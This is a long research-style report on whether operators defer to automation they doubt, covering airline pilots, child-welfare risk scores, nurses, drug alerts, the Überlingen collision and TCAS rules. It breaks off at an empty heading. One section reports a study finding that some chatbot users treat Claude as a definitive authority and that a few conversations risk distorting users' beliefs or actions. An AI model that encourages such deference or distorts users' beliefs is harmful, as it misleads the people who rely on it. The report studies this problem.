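Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, surveyed 273 pilots at one major airline as part of a study of boredom and complacency. The pilots described how they deal with automation they do not trust, and 85.3 per cent said they flew by hand as much as possible, weather and fatigue permitting. Only 6.2 per cent said they turned the automation on as soon as they could after take-off, and 12.1 per cent said they kept it on as long as possible.

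The pilots' comments are hard to reconcile with the presumption reading. One pilot treated the automation as if it were "a student pilot", and another watched it "like a bad copilot" whenever it changed modes. Both ranked the machine below themselves. A third pilot wrote that he disconnected it and flew by hand whenever he could not immediately work out why it was not doing what he wanted.

Pilots may describe their own habits too favorably, though. Many take pride in flying by hand, and few would want to admit that they avoid it. Bhana's sample was also experienced. More than four-fifths were aged between 41 and 60, and many said they drew on skills from less automated aircraft, so younger pilots might answer differently.

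The respondents were more critical of their colleagues than of themselves. One, who checked other pilots' flying for the airline, said most of those he flew with did not back up the automation with raw data and had "an unwarranted trust" in it. Another complained that his co-pilots used it far too much. The survey may have attracted unusually careful pilots, or people may notice this fault more readily in others than in themselves.

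A third of the 105 pilots who commented on automation in general mentioned the loss of traditional flying skills. One wrote that he became more dependent on the automation as he flew less by hand. This supports ICAO's concern about pilots who are afraid to go back to manual control, although losing skill is not the same as hesitating to take over. Bhana's article does not report how often pilots suspected the automation was wrong but left it on.

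### False data and hasty disconnections

The UK Civil Aviation Authority was concerned that pilots who were out of practice would become less inclined to disconnect the autopilot. For its review, *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation*, Wood (2004) read the existing research, searched two years of incident reports, and interviewed airline trainers, regulators and human factors specialists. Wood left a survey of ordinary airline pilots for later, so the review could not establish how many of them felt reluctant to disconnect it.

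Wood did find a 1998 study by Courteney, which covered 2,066 flights by crews at three British airlines. Crews had discarded the automation in 16 per cent of the events they reported. Another 33 per cent were "work-arounds", in which pilots got the system to do what they wanted by a method they had not been taught. In an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, many gave examples of entering incorrect or fictitious data to do this. For instance, a pilot who wants an earlier descent might enter a nonexistent tailwind.

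A pilot who gives a computer false information as a work-around is probably not in awe of it. But the pilot may also be trying to avoid switching the automation off, perhaps because he or she is out of practice at flying without it or because company rules favour using it. The Australian survey also found that pilots could transfer some of their responsibility for safety to automated systems. That seems more like what the students did in Skitka's experiments, when they off-loaded responsibility, than like fear of the machine.

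Some of Wood's incident reports described pilots who intervened too readily. When turbulence made the aircraft's speed vary, some crews disconnected the autopilot completely and raised or lowered the nose to control the speed by hand. This took them away from their assigned altitude. Wood thought they could probably have avoided flying by hand if they had understood the automation better.

These reports can't show whether hasty disconnection is more common than hesitation. Crews often filed a report because they had left their assigned altitude. A crew that hesitated while the speed settled would have had nothing to report, and neither would one that disconnected the autopilot and flew on without trouble. The reports also contained little detail, and Wood had not yet classified the 147 pages from the search.

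Pilots had little training in when to intervene, which may explain both their hesitation and their haste. According to Wood, they learned how the automation worked but got much less practice using it in realistic situations. Examiners had to evaluate pilots' handling of the autopilot and flight management system only once every three years, and the rules did not specify how well pilots had to perform.

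Wood gave an example of how confusing this can be. A pilot sets the autopilot to descend at a chosen rate, and a controller then asks for 3,000 feet per minute to avoid other traffic. The aircraft does not have enough drag to hold its speed in such a fast descent, so it accelerates to its speed limit. Most autopilots then reduce the rate of descent to protect the aircraft. The pilot now has neither the speed he selected nor the descent the controller wanted, although the automation has worked as its designers intended. If he waits before taking over, he may simply be trying to work out whether anything is broken.

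According to SKYbrary, pilots also depend on automation partly because they don't know the automated systems well enough to use only some of them. Practicing hand-flying would do little to solve that problem.

### The closest evidence of reluctance in pilots

One finding in Wood's review comes very close to ICAO's definition. Wood wrote that pilots in studies by Mosier and her colleagues "were reluctant to correct automation errors" even after they had recognised and acknowledged that the automation was not doing what they expected.

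It is less clear whether the pilots thought the automation was wrong. Someone who sees a discrepancy may decide that his own expectation was mistaken, especially if the system is usually right. Wood attributed the reluctance to over-reliance on reliable automation and did not mention fear or deference. He also did not report how many pilots behaved this way or what reasons they gave. Still, Wood's account is better evidence for ICAO's paragraph than either of ICAO's examples.

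Wood also described an approach to Addis Ababa in which the crew noticed a conflict but still believed the automation. A radio beacon and the flight management system both indicated that the aircraft was on course, but a second beacon indicated otherwise. The crew also heard an unexpected altitude call-out and then a warning that they were too close to the ground. The aircraft was between 4.5 and 7.7 nautical miles off track.

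The crew initially believed the first beacon because the flight management system matched it. But the beacon was faulty and had caused the error in the flight management system, so the crew had mistaken one error for two independent readings. They had plenty of evidence that something was wrong, but they seem to have been misled rather than intimidated.

*Some lessons learned about pilots and flight deck automated systems* also contains Abbott's remark about reluctance to intervene, and adds that pilots "in effect" delegate authority to the automation. People usually delegate to subordinates, as when a captain lets a first officer fly the approach. A captain who delegates too much may fail to supervise, but he does not regard the first officer as his superior. So even when specialists describe the machine as having authority, they may not mean the kind that makes it presumptuous to disagree.

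### Sorting the pilot evidence

The US regulator also paid for an attempt to collect the evidence on every concern about cockpit automation, led by Ken Funk of Oregon State University and Beth Lyall of the consultancy Research Integrations. *Flight deck automation issues* (Funk, 1999) identified the concerns from pilots and other experts, accident and incident reports, experiments and earlier surveys. *Identifying Flight Deck Automation Issues* (Funk and Lyall, 2000) described how they then compiled evidence on each concern and made it available to the industry.

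This method separates the question of how many people worry about something from the question of whether it happens. It needs some care, because an expert's opinion is much weaker evidence than an experiment, and the same study can turn up several times under different names. The pilot evidence above can be sorted in a similar way:

| Evidence | Do pilots hesitate to take over? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
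| Mosier's pilots, as Wood described them | Yes, even after noticing a discrepancy | They may have believed the automation |
| Abbott's lessons | Yes, sometimes | No figure for how often |
| Comments on lost skill in Bhana's survey | Possibly | Lost skill is not hesitation |
| Orlady's second round of calls | Possibly less than people feared | The question was about skill |
| Hand-flying in Bhana's survey | Apparently not | Pilots described their own habits |
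| Disconnections in turbulence, from Wood | No, some act too soon | Harmless hesitation goes unreported |
| Discarded automation, from Courteney | Not always | The automation need not have been faulty |

The evidence against hesitation shows that many pilots are willing to switch the automation off. But ICAO claimed only that "some" pilots are reluctant, and a survey in which most pilots sound confident can't refute that. To test the claim, researchers would have to ask pilots about particular occasions when they suspected a fault, what they thought was happening, and how long they waited.

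### Silence towards colleagues

Researchers have studied how often people stay silent when they disagree with each other, and why. For *Silence That May Kill* (2012), Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline about occasions when they could have spoken up about a safety concern. They said they had spoken up only about half the time. Their reasons for staying silent included fear of punishment and of damaging relationships.

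These crew members admitted that they had noticed a problem, thought it worth mentioning and kept quiet. The automation surveys contain few similar admissions. Airline staff will evidently admit this in a questionnaire, so the shortage probably has more to do with the surveys' questions than with pilots' pride.

However, the silence was towards colleagues, so it isn't evidence that anyone feels the same about an autopilot. It is relevant to automation mainly when one person has to ask another to overrule the machine, as when a first officer wants the captain to disconnect the autothrottle.

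### A limit on disagreement

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have described something closer to automation intimidation. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether the agency should investigate. Since 2016 a statistical tool has given screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. The score is advisory, but screeners need a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating when the score is among the highest.

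For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Anna Kawakami and her colleagues interviewed and observed child welfare workers who used a scoring tool. The workers often knew things about a family that the tool did not take into account, and they had their own views of what it did well and badly. Some also felt pressure from the organisation not to disagree with the score too often.

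Such pressure could make operators comply despite their doubts, even if none of them is in awe of the tool. A hypothetical screener might doubt 20 scores in a month but think she can reject only 10 without attracting attention. She will probably reject the 10 she is most sure are wrong and go along with the other 10. She would then be deferring to her employer rather than to the tool, which closely resembles ICAO's "management pressure".

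A screener can also disagree with the score without thinking it is wrong. The tool estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years, but screeners worry more about whether the child is safe now. A high score may be accurate and still be a poor reason to send an investigator this week. This makes the third of the four questions, whether the operator judged the automation to be wrong, harder to answer here than in a cockpit with a working airspeed indicator.

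In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues studied records from the same agency. A technical fault had made the tool show some wrong scores, which gave them a natural experiment. They could calculate what each score should have been and compare it with the one on the screener's display.

Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. If intimidation had been strong and general, they would have followed the wrong scores about as often as the right ones.

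The two studies are compatible. A screener who saves her disagreements for the worst mistakes will overrule wrong scores more often than right ones, as De-Arteaga and her colleagues found, and still go along with some scores she doubts. The pressure may also have increased between the tool's early years, when the records were made, and the later interviews. The records show what screeners decided but not what they thought of the scores. Screeners may have relied mainly on what the caller told them and never noticed that the score was odd.

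Even so, no study of pilots offers this combination of workers' own explanations and a record of what they did when the machine was wrong. The interviews suggest that some workers do comply despite doubt, and that they can do so because managers monitor disagreement, though the records suggest that such compliance was far from universal.

### When the operator cannot override

Some hospital staff say they have no way to overrule the software. National Nurses United, a US nurses' union, surveyed nurses about AI in 2024 and reported that some could not change computer-generated scores or assessments that did not match their own clinical judgement.

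The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, so it has an interest in finding problems, and nurses who dislike the technology may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the complaint should be distinguished from intimidation. If the software does not let a nurse correct a score, her compliance does not show whether she would have been willing to overrule it, and assertiveness training would not help her.

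### Treating a chatbot as an authority

Chatbot users can ignore the advice they get, and usually no manager tracks how often they do. A study from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, therefore comes closer to showing whether people willingly treat a machine as an authority. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and his colleagues used automated methods to analyse about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions, and for circumstances that might make this more likely, including "authority projection", in which the user treats the AI as a definitive authority.

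Some users deferred to Claude in this way, and a few addressed it as a superior. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential for distortion, though the rate was higher when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. With so many conversations, a rare pattern can still affect a lot of people.

This is some of the best evidence that people can treat a machine as though it outranked them, but it does not show that they doubt the machine and obey anyway. Users tended to give better ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion, which suggests that they were pleased with the advice rather than intimidated by it. The conversations do not show what most users did afterwards. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how its product appears, although the results it published were not especially flattering.

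### Why doctors ignore drug alerts

Doctors often overrule electronic prescribing software, which may warn them about an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unusual dose. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Heleen van der Sijs and her colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts.

Doctors are often right to override automated alerts. Karen Nanji and her colleagues (2014) found that doctors treating outpatients overrode about half of the alerts they received, and that about half of those overrides were appropriate. The other half show that a high override rate is not a sign of good judgement. A doctor can dismiss an alert without reading it, and so without noticing a conflict or weighing the evidence.

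These doctors differ from people who defer partly because most alerts have little value. If only one alert in 20 matters, a doctor who dismisses every alert will be right 19 times out of 20. Someone using an autopilot that is right on 99 flights out of 100 learns to defer to it. Both habits are reasonable on average, but they lead the doctor to dismiss the alert that matters and the autopilot's user to accept its rare error.

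People are probably also less likely to defer to a system when they have already made their own decision. A doctor has already chosen a drug when the alert appears, so obeying it means changing her mind. Deutsch and Gerard's students also gave way less often when they had committed themselves to an answer first. A captain who leaves the autothrottle engaged usually hasn't made a separate decision about thrust that he would have to reverse.

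Dismissing an alert also takes the doctor less effort than obeying it, because she can dismiss it with one click but may have to find another drug if she obeys. The captain complies by doing nothing, while overriding gives him more work, perhaps requiring skills he has not used for a while. Overriding also takes more effort for the child-welfare screener when she needs a supervisor's approval to reject a high score.

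These differences predict behaviour better than a general tendency to defer to machines or distrust them. They also explain how the same person can do both. A doctor may dismiss a dozen drug alerts in a morning and then accept an AI system's reading of a scan that she doubts, because the system is usually right and her hospital reviews every disagreement. Pilots also sometimes disregard a collision-avoidance system's commands, although obeying them is nearly always safer.

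## How aviation has responded, and with what results

Regulators and airlines have mostly dealt with the causes of automation intimidation without using the term. They have told pilots to practise flying by hand, written policies on when to use automation, trained crews to challenge each other, and required controls that switch the automation off. For collision avoidance, however, they require pilots to follow the system's instructions. Very few of these measures have been tested to see whether they make a pilot who doubts the automation more likely to overrule it.

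### Practice for pilots who doubt themselves

In 1992, ICAO proposed to remedy pilots' low confidence by having them spend training time flying with failed automated systems. Under Lee and Moray's model, this should increase pilots' confidence in their own flying. It may also reduce their trust in the automation, since they have seen it fail.

ICAO distinguished "surface" competence, which is enough for normal operations, from "real" competence, which survives stress and a high workload. Real competence requires pilots to keep practising a skill well after they have learned it, so a single demonstration would not have satisfied ICAO. A captain who has disconnected the autothrottle once, when told to in a quiet simulator, may still hesitate to do it at 300 feet in the rain.

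ICAO also suggested using the simulator to replay incidents and accidents in which automation had played a part, as airlines already did with dangerous wind patterns. This seems the better exercise for countering automation intimidation. When an instructor announces that the autothrottle has failed, the trainee only has to fly. If the autothrottle holds the speed 40 knots too high without warning, the trainee must also check the speed, notice the error and judge that the automation is wrong.

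In a 1985 report on pilots new to the Boeing 767, one of the studies ICAO summarised, Renwick Curry concluded that airlines should train pilots to "turn it off" when something odd happened, rather than try to "program" their way out. That advice is useful late in an approach, when a pilot has little time to reprogram the system.

Later guidance has concentrated on manual flying. In 1996 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied how crews and automated flight decks work together. A working group from government and industry returned to the subject in 2013 with *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, which made 28 findings and 18 recommendations. The first recommendation was for standards and guidance on manual flight. The group was worried about pilots losing knowledge as well as skills, and about the growing complexity of aircraft systems and operations.

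Also in 2013, the FAA sent airlines a safety alert about an increase in manual handling errors. *Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, cites that alert and attributes 63 of 270 fatal accidents between 2005 and 2025 to errors in manual handling or the use of the primary flight controls. Both are reasons to practise hand-flying, but they concern how well pilots fly, not whether they take over when they should. A captain who lands much too fast because he did not overrule the autothrottle may have made no handling error.

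Hand-flying also gives hesitant pilots only part of what they need, because a pilot can fly an approach well by hand and still not know whether the autopilot is doing something wrong. ICAO noted that pilots who had been away from an advanced aircraft lost more proficiency than those who had been away from an older one, and that the loss was in operating the flight guidance system. Pilots were also worried about their mental skills, because electronic maps had made it so easy to know where they were.

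According to Flight Safety Foundation, a European panel concluded that European aviation was "well defended" against problems between crews and automation, as long as people implemented the regulations and best practices, which is a lot to assume. The panel still proposed changes to the requirements for manual flying skills, recurrent training, and instruction in managing automation.

### What exposure to failures does

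Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin tested something close to ICAO's advice, using its simulated life-support system. In an experiment published in 2008, some participants saw the automated aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen the failures checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly. The training reduced the risk of following a wrong diagnosis but did not remove it.

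The benefit seems to depend on the type of failure, since Bahner and colleagues found no such improvement when trainees had only seen the aid miss faults. If people prepare only for the kind of failure they have seen, a pilot who has trained only on autothrottle failures that set off a warning light and a chime is not ready for an autothrottle that stays engaged at the wrong speed.

In a related experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did. A few failures in the simulator might therefore counteract many uneventful flights, although nobody knows how long the effect would last once an airline pilot went back to months of automation that works.

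The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that practice alone does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results do not really contradict this if "prevent" means "eliminate", but they suggest that giving up on training would be a mistake.

All of this research is about people who fail to check the automation or who wrongly believe it. More checking usefully raises more doubts, but the research does not show what people then do about them. To test ICAO's advice directly, researchers would have to train two groups of pilots differently, let both notice the same fault, and measure how long each waited before taking over.

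### Company policy

A confident pilot may still leave the autothrottle engaged if he expects trouble for disconnecting it. ICAO told managers to state clearly how far they expected crews to use the automation, and to explain and discuss their reasons. It added that instructors, check pilots and senior managers should follow the same rules. This last point is probably the most important for reducing intimidation, because a policy that permits manual flying does little if the check pilot shows disapproval whenever somebody disconnects the autopilot.

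ICAO also wanted guidelines on when to use automation and, "more importantly, when not to use it". It did not write any itself because it thought the right policy would depend on the airline. As an example, it printed a statement that Delta Air Lines had adopted in 1990.

Delta's statement says that automation exists to help pilots do their jobs. It calls the pilot "the most complex, capable and flexible component of the air transport system", and so the best judge of which resources to use. Pilots had to be proficient at every level of automation and able to switch between levels. The airline's training, checklists, manuals and equipment purchases all had to conform to the statement.

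A Delta pilot who disconnected the autothrottle could therefore cite a company document that gave him that choice. But the statement is about choosing a suitable level of automation. It contains no instructions for a suspected fault and no assurance that a pilot won't be blamed for a needless disconnection. Its priorities, in order, are safety, passenger comfort, public relations, schedule and economy, and a go-around is bad for the last four.

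Not every airline took Delta's view. US investigators found that Asiana Airlines, whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 after a slow approach, emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage manual flying on normal flights. Under such a policy, each disconnection of the automation needs an explanation. ICAO also wanted airlines to standardise their procedures, but pilots in Earl Wiener's study of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 thought that each pilot should decide when to use the automatic features.

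In November 2022 the FAA published AC 120-123, an advisory circular on flightpath management that encourages airlines to organise their policies around the aircraft's path instead of its automation. Under the circular, pilots remain responsible for the path whichever systems are engaged, and airlines should give them chances to fly by hand. This helps a pilot who doubts the automation, because he can intervene when the aircraft is too fast without having to prove that the autothrottle is faulty. Advisory circulars are guidance, so an airline can usually comply with the underlying regulations in other ways.

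IATA's 2026 paper covers similar topics for airlines worldwide and includes a sample policy for airlines' operations manuals. The task force that produced it included training managers from Lufthansa, Emirates, Air Canada and Delta, along with people from Airbus and Boeing. They know what an airline can realistically do, but they are also advising their own employers and customers.

Another FAA circular, AC 120-71B, covers procedures and monitoring, and tells pilots to keep "mentally flying" while the autopilot is engaged. *FAA's AC great advice for dealing with the Pilot-COMPUTER Interface*, an article by the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, explains that pilots should anticipate each climb, turn and descent, and check the display of active modes after every change they make. This should help them notice problems, but it helps less with deciding whether the pilot or the autopilot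 is wrong. The article cites a survey of 145 airline pilots, who reported about two episodes of mode confusion each per year. A pilot who has often been confused by an autopilot that was working properly has a decent reason to wait before intervening.

### The slow work at ICAO

In August 2019, Canada, Peru, Trinidad and Tobago and the United States submitted a paper to ICAO's Assembly on pilots' dependence on automation. ATW's *US-led group urges ICAO to study cockpit automation dependence* quotes their concern that worries about human error on the flight deck were adding to the pressure for even more automation. The four countries asked ICAO to set up a panel on training and licensing to develop recommendations for maintaining manual flying skills. They also asked it to recommend that countries identify and mitigate automation dependency.

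ICAO did set up the panel. In April 2026, nearly seven years after the four countries' request, its 13 current tasks included automation dependency (Straume, 2026, *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)*). A second panel discussed both automation dependency and effective CRM training in 2025, according to Barsanti (2026, *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) Flight Operations Panel (FLTOPSP)*).

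Neither paper describes any recommendation on automation dependency. Both were reports to the air traffic controllers' federation and concentrated on matters that affect controllers, so the panels may have got further than the papers show. International rules for pilots are slow to change in any case, so an airline that wanted to deal with the problem in 2019 would have done better not to wait for them.

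### Speaking up about the automation

CRM addresses the problem of pilots who notice something wrong but keep quiet. ICAO thought that automated aircraft might need their own version of CRM. Early research suggested that crews talked less as automation increased. Each pilot also had a separate computer screen, so one could no longer easily see what the other had selected. ICAO also cited evidence that risk increased when the co-pilot was flying and the captain was monitoring, partly because the captain's role was then ambiguous.

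Many airlines teach graded challenges, in which the monitoring pilot speaks more directly each time. A common version is PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency). Suppose the captain is flying an approach with the autothrottle engaged. At 1,500 feet the aircraft is 25 knots too fast and not slowing down.

The first officer begins with a probe, asking whether the captain has seen the speed. The captain replies that the autothrottle will take care of it. She then alerts him to what she thinks is wrong: the speed is still 25 knots high, and the autothrottle is not reducing thrust. If he does nothing, she challenges him to disconnect the autothrottle or go around. At the emergency step, she orders him to "Go around" and takes control if she has to.

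Each step in the script is more specific than the last, which counteracts the softening that politeness theory predicts. With the script, a first officer who speaks bluntly is also following her training, so the captain has less reason to take it personally.

Under the two-challenge rule, if the flying pilot does not respond properly to two challenges, the monitoring pilot assumes that he is incapacitated and takes over. This works well for a captain who has fainted, but less well for the captain in this example, who is conscious and has given a reasonable answer about autothrottles. To apply the rule, the first officer must decide that his answer was not good enough, and so overrule both the captain and the autothrottle.

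A numerical limit would probably help a pilot who hesitates to overrule the automation. Flight Safety Foundation's widely used criteria for a stable approach allow no more than 20 knots above the reference speed at 1,000 feet in cloud, or at 500 feet in clear weather. If the aircraft is faster than that, the crew should go around. The pilot can check the speed on the airspeed indicator and doesn't have to decide who is at fault.

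Even so, the foundation's project on go-arounds found that crews continued about 97 per cent of unstable approaches. Most of those approaches presumably ended in safe landings, which would have taught the crews that they could ignore the limit. The figure covers every kind of unstable approach, and most had nothing to do with faulty automation, but it suggests that a clear rule is not enough to make pilots act.

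The evidence for CRM is mixed. Eduardo Salas and his colleagues reviewed evaluations of the training in 2001 and 2006. Participants generally liked the training, and it often improved their attitudes and behaviour in the simulator, but its effect on safety remained uncertain. The airline crew members who told Bienefeld and Grote that they often kept quiet worked in Europe, where CRM training was by then required, though they might have spoken up even less without it.

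CRM also cannot help if neither pilot has noticed anything, as was probably the case with the pairs in Skitka's experiment. A captain who is flying and leaves the autothrottle engaged despite doubting it could disconnect it without challenging anyone. CRM can still help him, because a first officer who shares his doubt may say so.

### The off switch

Aviation has given pilots both the means and the legal right to overrule the automation. US certification rules for large aircraft require each pilot to have a quick way to disconnect the autopilot and the autothrottle without letting go of the controls. The crew must also be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while the autothrottle is engaged. This last requirement addresses the kind of difficulty faced by the pilot leaving Newark, who struggled with his throttles before he disconnected them.

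Under ICAO's international rules of the air, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft. US law gives the captain similar authority and allows them to break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires. But a chief pilot can still ask the captain awkward questions about using that authority. It also belongs to the captain, so a first officer who disconnects the autopilot against the captain's wishes can't rely on it in the same way.

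The pilots' international federation, IFALPA, currently holds that pilots must be able to override or disengage automated systems instantly and must keep ultimate authority over the aircraft. It also asks for clear indications, intuitive controls and thorough training. This position is to be expected from a body that exists to defend the profession, but it is sensible whenever the pilot can see an error that the automation cannot detect.

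Some modern airliners, however, are built to override the pilot in certain situations. ICAO noted in 1992 that the newest aircraft had control systems designed to prevent them from exceeding safe limits. In normal operation, for example, the pilot of an Airbus A320 who pulls the sidestick fully back will not stall the aircraft, because the computers limit how far the nose can rise.

Off switches do little to reduce automation intimidation itself. The captain in ICAO's Boston example could disconnect the autothrottle and had the authority to do so. Better switches help pilots who have decided to act but can't find the button.

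### Tested or only adopted

| Measure | Cause it addresses | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to failures in training | Too much trust, low self-confidence | Small experiments found more checking, mainly for the type of failure people had seen |
| Manual flying practice | Low self-confidence | Accident data support the need for it, but do not show that pilots take over sooner |
| Automation and flight-path policies | Management pressure | Widely adopted, with no good comparison of airlines with and without them |
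| CRM training | Silence | Better attitudes and simulator behaviour, uncertain effect on accidents |
| Two-challenge rule | Silence | Little evidence from cases where the automation was at fault |
| Stable-approach limits | Uncertainty about when to act | Crews usually continue the approach anyway |
| Disconnect controls and legal authority | Lack of power to override | They make overriding possible, not more likely |

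Flying has become much safer since 1992, and some of these measures may have contributed. But airlines introduced them alongside better aircraft, better terrain warnings and other improvements in training, so the overall accident rate can't show which measures worked. It is even weaker evidence of whether they worked by making pilots more willing to overrule a machine.

Simulators would make it fairly easy to test properly whether training with silent autothrottle faults helps. An airline could give half its crews this training and the other half the usual training, then have both groups fly the same simulated approach, with the aircraft at the wrong speed. Pausing the simulator to ask each pilot what they believed would separate those who had not noticed the problem from those who were hesitating, although the question might prompt some of them to act.

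### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev was taking a party of schoolchildren to Spain. A controller in Zurich was working two positions alone, with some of his equipment out of service for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

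Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems commanded the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. The Boeing's crew obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend on the controller's instruction. A co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about either command, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

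This is almost exactly the opposite of automation intimidation. The crew noticed that a person and a machine disagreed, and they overrode the machine. The co-pilot had no formal duties on that flight and was speaking to a senior colleague, so the authority gradient probably mattered, but here it worked against the automation. Graded challenges might have helped him insist that they follow the automation.

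The crew's decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. The controller had radar and had given the same order twice. German investigators also found that the rules on collision-avoidance systems were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the system as an additional aid and gave priority to the controller's instructions.

ICAO tightened the rules in 2003. Pilots must now follow the collision-avoidance system's command even if a controller has told them otherwise, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may refuse only if obeying would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such a command, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

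### Why the collision-avoidance system comes first

The system, called TCAS, exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft. It estimates how soon another aircraft will reach its closest point, and issues a command if that is a few tens of seconds away. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate over a data link, so when one selects a descent, the other selects a climb.

A pilot who disobeys therefore upsets a plan that another crew is already following. At Überlingen, the possible combinations were roughly these:

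| Boeing | Tupolev | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Descends on TCAS command | Climbs on TCAS command | The aircraft separate quickly |
| Descends on TCAS command | Stays level | They separate more slowly |
| Stays level | Descends on controller's instruction | They separate, perhaps by too little |
| Descends on TCAS command | Descends on controller's instruction | They stay at similar heights, as happened |

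The controller's plan might have worked if both crews had followed it, and the system's plan almost certainly would have. Instead, each crew followed a different plan, which was the worst of the available options.

The earlier threshold for overriding, *B* / (*A* + *B*), was only about 1 per cent when a needless override meant a go-around. But needlessly overriding a collision-avoidance command can itself cause a collision. If that makes the harm from a needless override, *B*, as great as the harm from wrongly complying, *A*, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A pilot who thinks there is a 16 per cent chance that the automation is wrong should therefore break off the approach in the first case but obey the command in the second.

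So a pilot who suspects a collision-avoidance command is mistaken should still follow it, as the rules require, unless doing so would obviously fly the aircraft into something else.

Compliance is still incomplete. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, has continued to find pilots who respond late, too weakly or occasionally in the wrong direction. The system needs two crews, which makes small failures add up. If each crew complied 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would comply in only 81 per cent of encounters. (The 90 per cent is an illustration, and most of the remaining encounters would not end in a collision, because one aircraft moving the right way is often enough.)

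Some of the wrong responses came from confusion rather than disobedience. An older spoken command, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", told pilots to reduce their rate of climb or descent, but some increased it. A later version of the software replaced this command with "Level off" and was better at reversing its commands when one of the aircraft was not following them.

### Authority by situation

Aviation gives the decision to the pilot or the machine depending on which is likely to do better in a particular situation, and tries to settle this before the flight.

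| Disagreement | What the crew should normally do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autothrottle holds an excessive speed | Correct the thrust, disconnect it or go around | The instruments show the error, and overriding usually costs little |
| TCAS commands a climb, controller orders a descent | Climb | The other aircraft may be following a coordinated command |
| TCAS commands a descent, ground-proximity warning sounds | Respond to the ground-proximity warning | Another aircraft may miss, but the ground will not |
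| TCAS commands a climb, stall warning sounds | Respond to the stall warning | A stalled aircraft cannot complete the climb |

These cases differ partly in how much time the pilot has to check the automation. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry wrote in 1980, in design principles that ICAO's circular reprinted, that most operators will try to check whether an alarm is valid if they don't have to respond at once, so designers should make checking quick and accurate. A pilot can check an autothrottle against the airspeed indicator in a second or two, but a pilot who gets a collision-avoidance command at night can't check in time where the other aircraft is going.

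This makes it harder to train pilots out of intimidation. A course that taught them only to distrust automation, or to trust their own judgement over it, would help them deal with a faulty autothrottle but make them worse at avoiding another aircraft. Pilots have to know which kind of disagreement they are in, and the crew at Überlingen had about half a minute to work that out from contradictory documents.

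On most airliners, the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and fly a collision-avoidance command by hand, so a pilot who freezes fails to follow it. In 2009 Airbus introduced a function, first on the A380, that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. On aircraft with this function, the autopilot follows the command even if the pilot is reluctant to intervene, and the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot if the manoeuvre looks wrong.

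## Responses in medicine, nuclear power, the military and AI assistants

Pilots have a disconnect button on the controls and the legal authority to use it, but many nurses, reactor operators and soldiers can overrule an automated system only under certain conditions or with someone else's approval. In the United States, lawmakers are still debating whether a hospital may punish a nurse for rejecting a computer's recommendation.

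### Software that clinicians can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. Its January 2026 guidance explains when software that advises doctors and nurses does not count as a device. One condition is that doctors and nurses can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or corrupted patient data. For example, a doctor who sees that a recommendation was made without a kidney test result has a specific reason to doubt it.

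The FDA does not extend this exemption to urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. For example, it does not intend to enforce the device rules on software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It reasons that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. The evidence for this is mixed, since time pressure did not make the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment abandon correct estimates more often. Even so, a doctor who must decide quickly will probably not read an explanation of the algorithm.

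The guidance replaced a 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had complained that the older version held back innovation with conditions the law did not clearly require. The FDA now tolerates software that offers a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate. This might encourage deference a little, because a single recommendation is closer to a command than a list of options is, and pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study did worse with wrong commands than with wrong status reports.

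The FDA's guidance is nonbinding and addressed to developers, so it does not give clinicians a right to override a recommendation or protect them if they do. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. A stronger test would include deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many of them clinicians reject.

### Protection for clinicians who override

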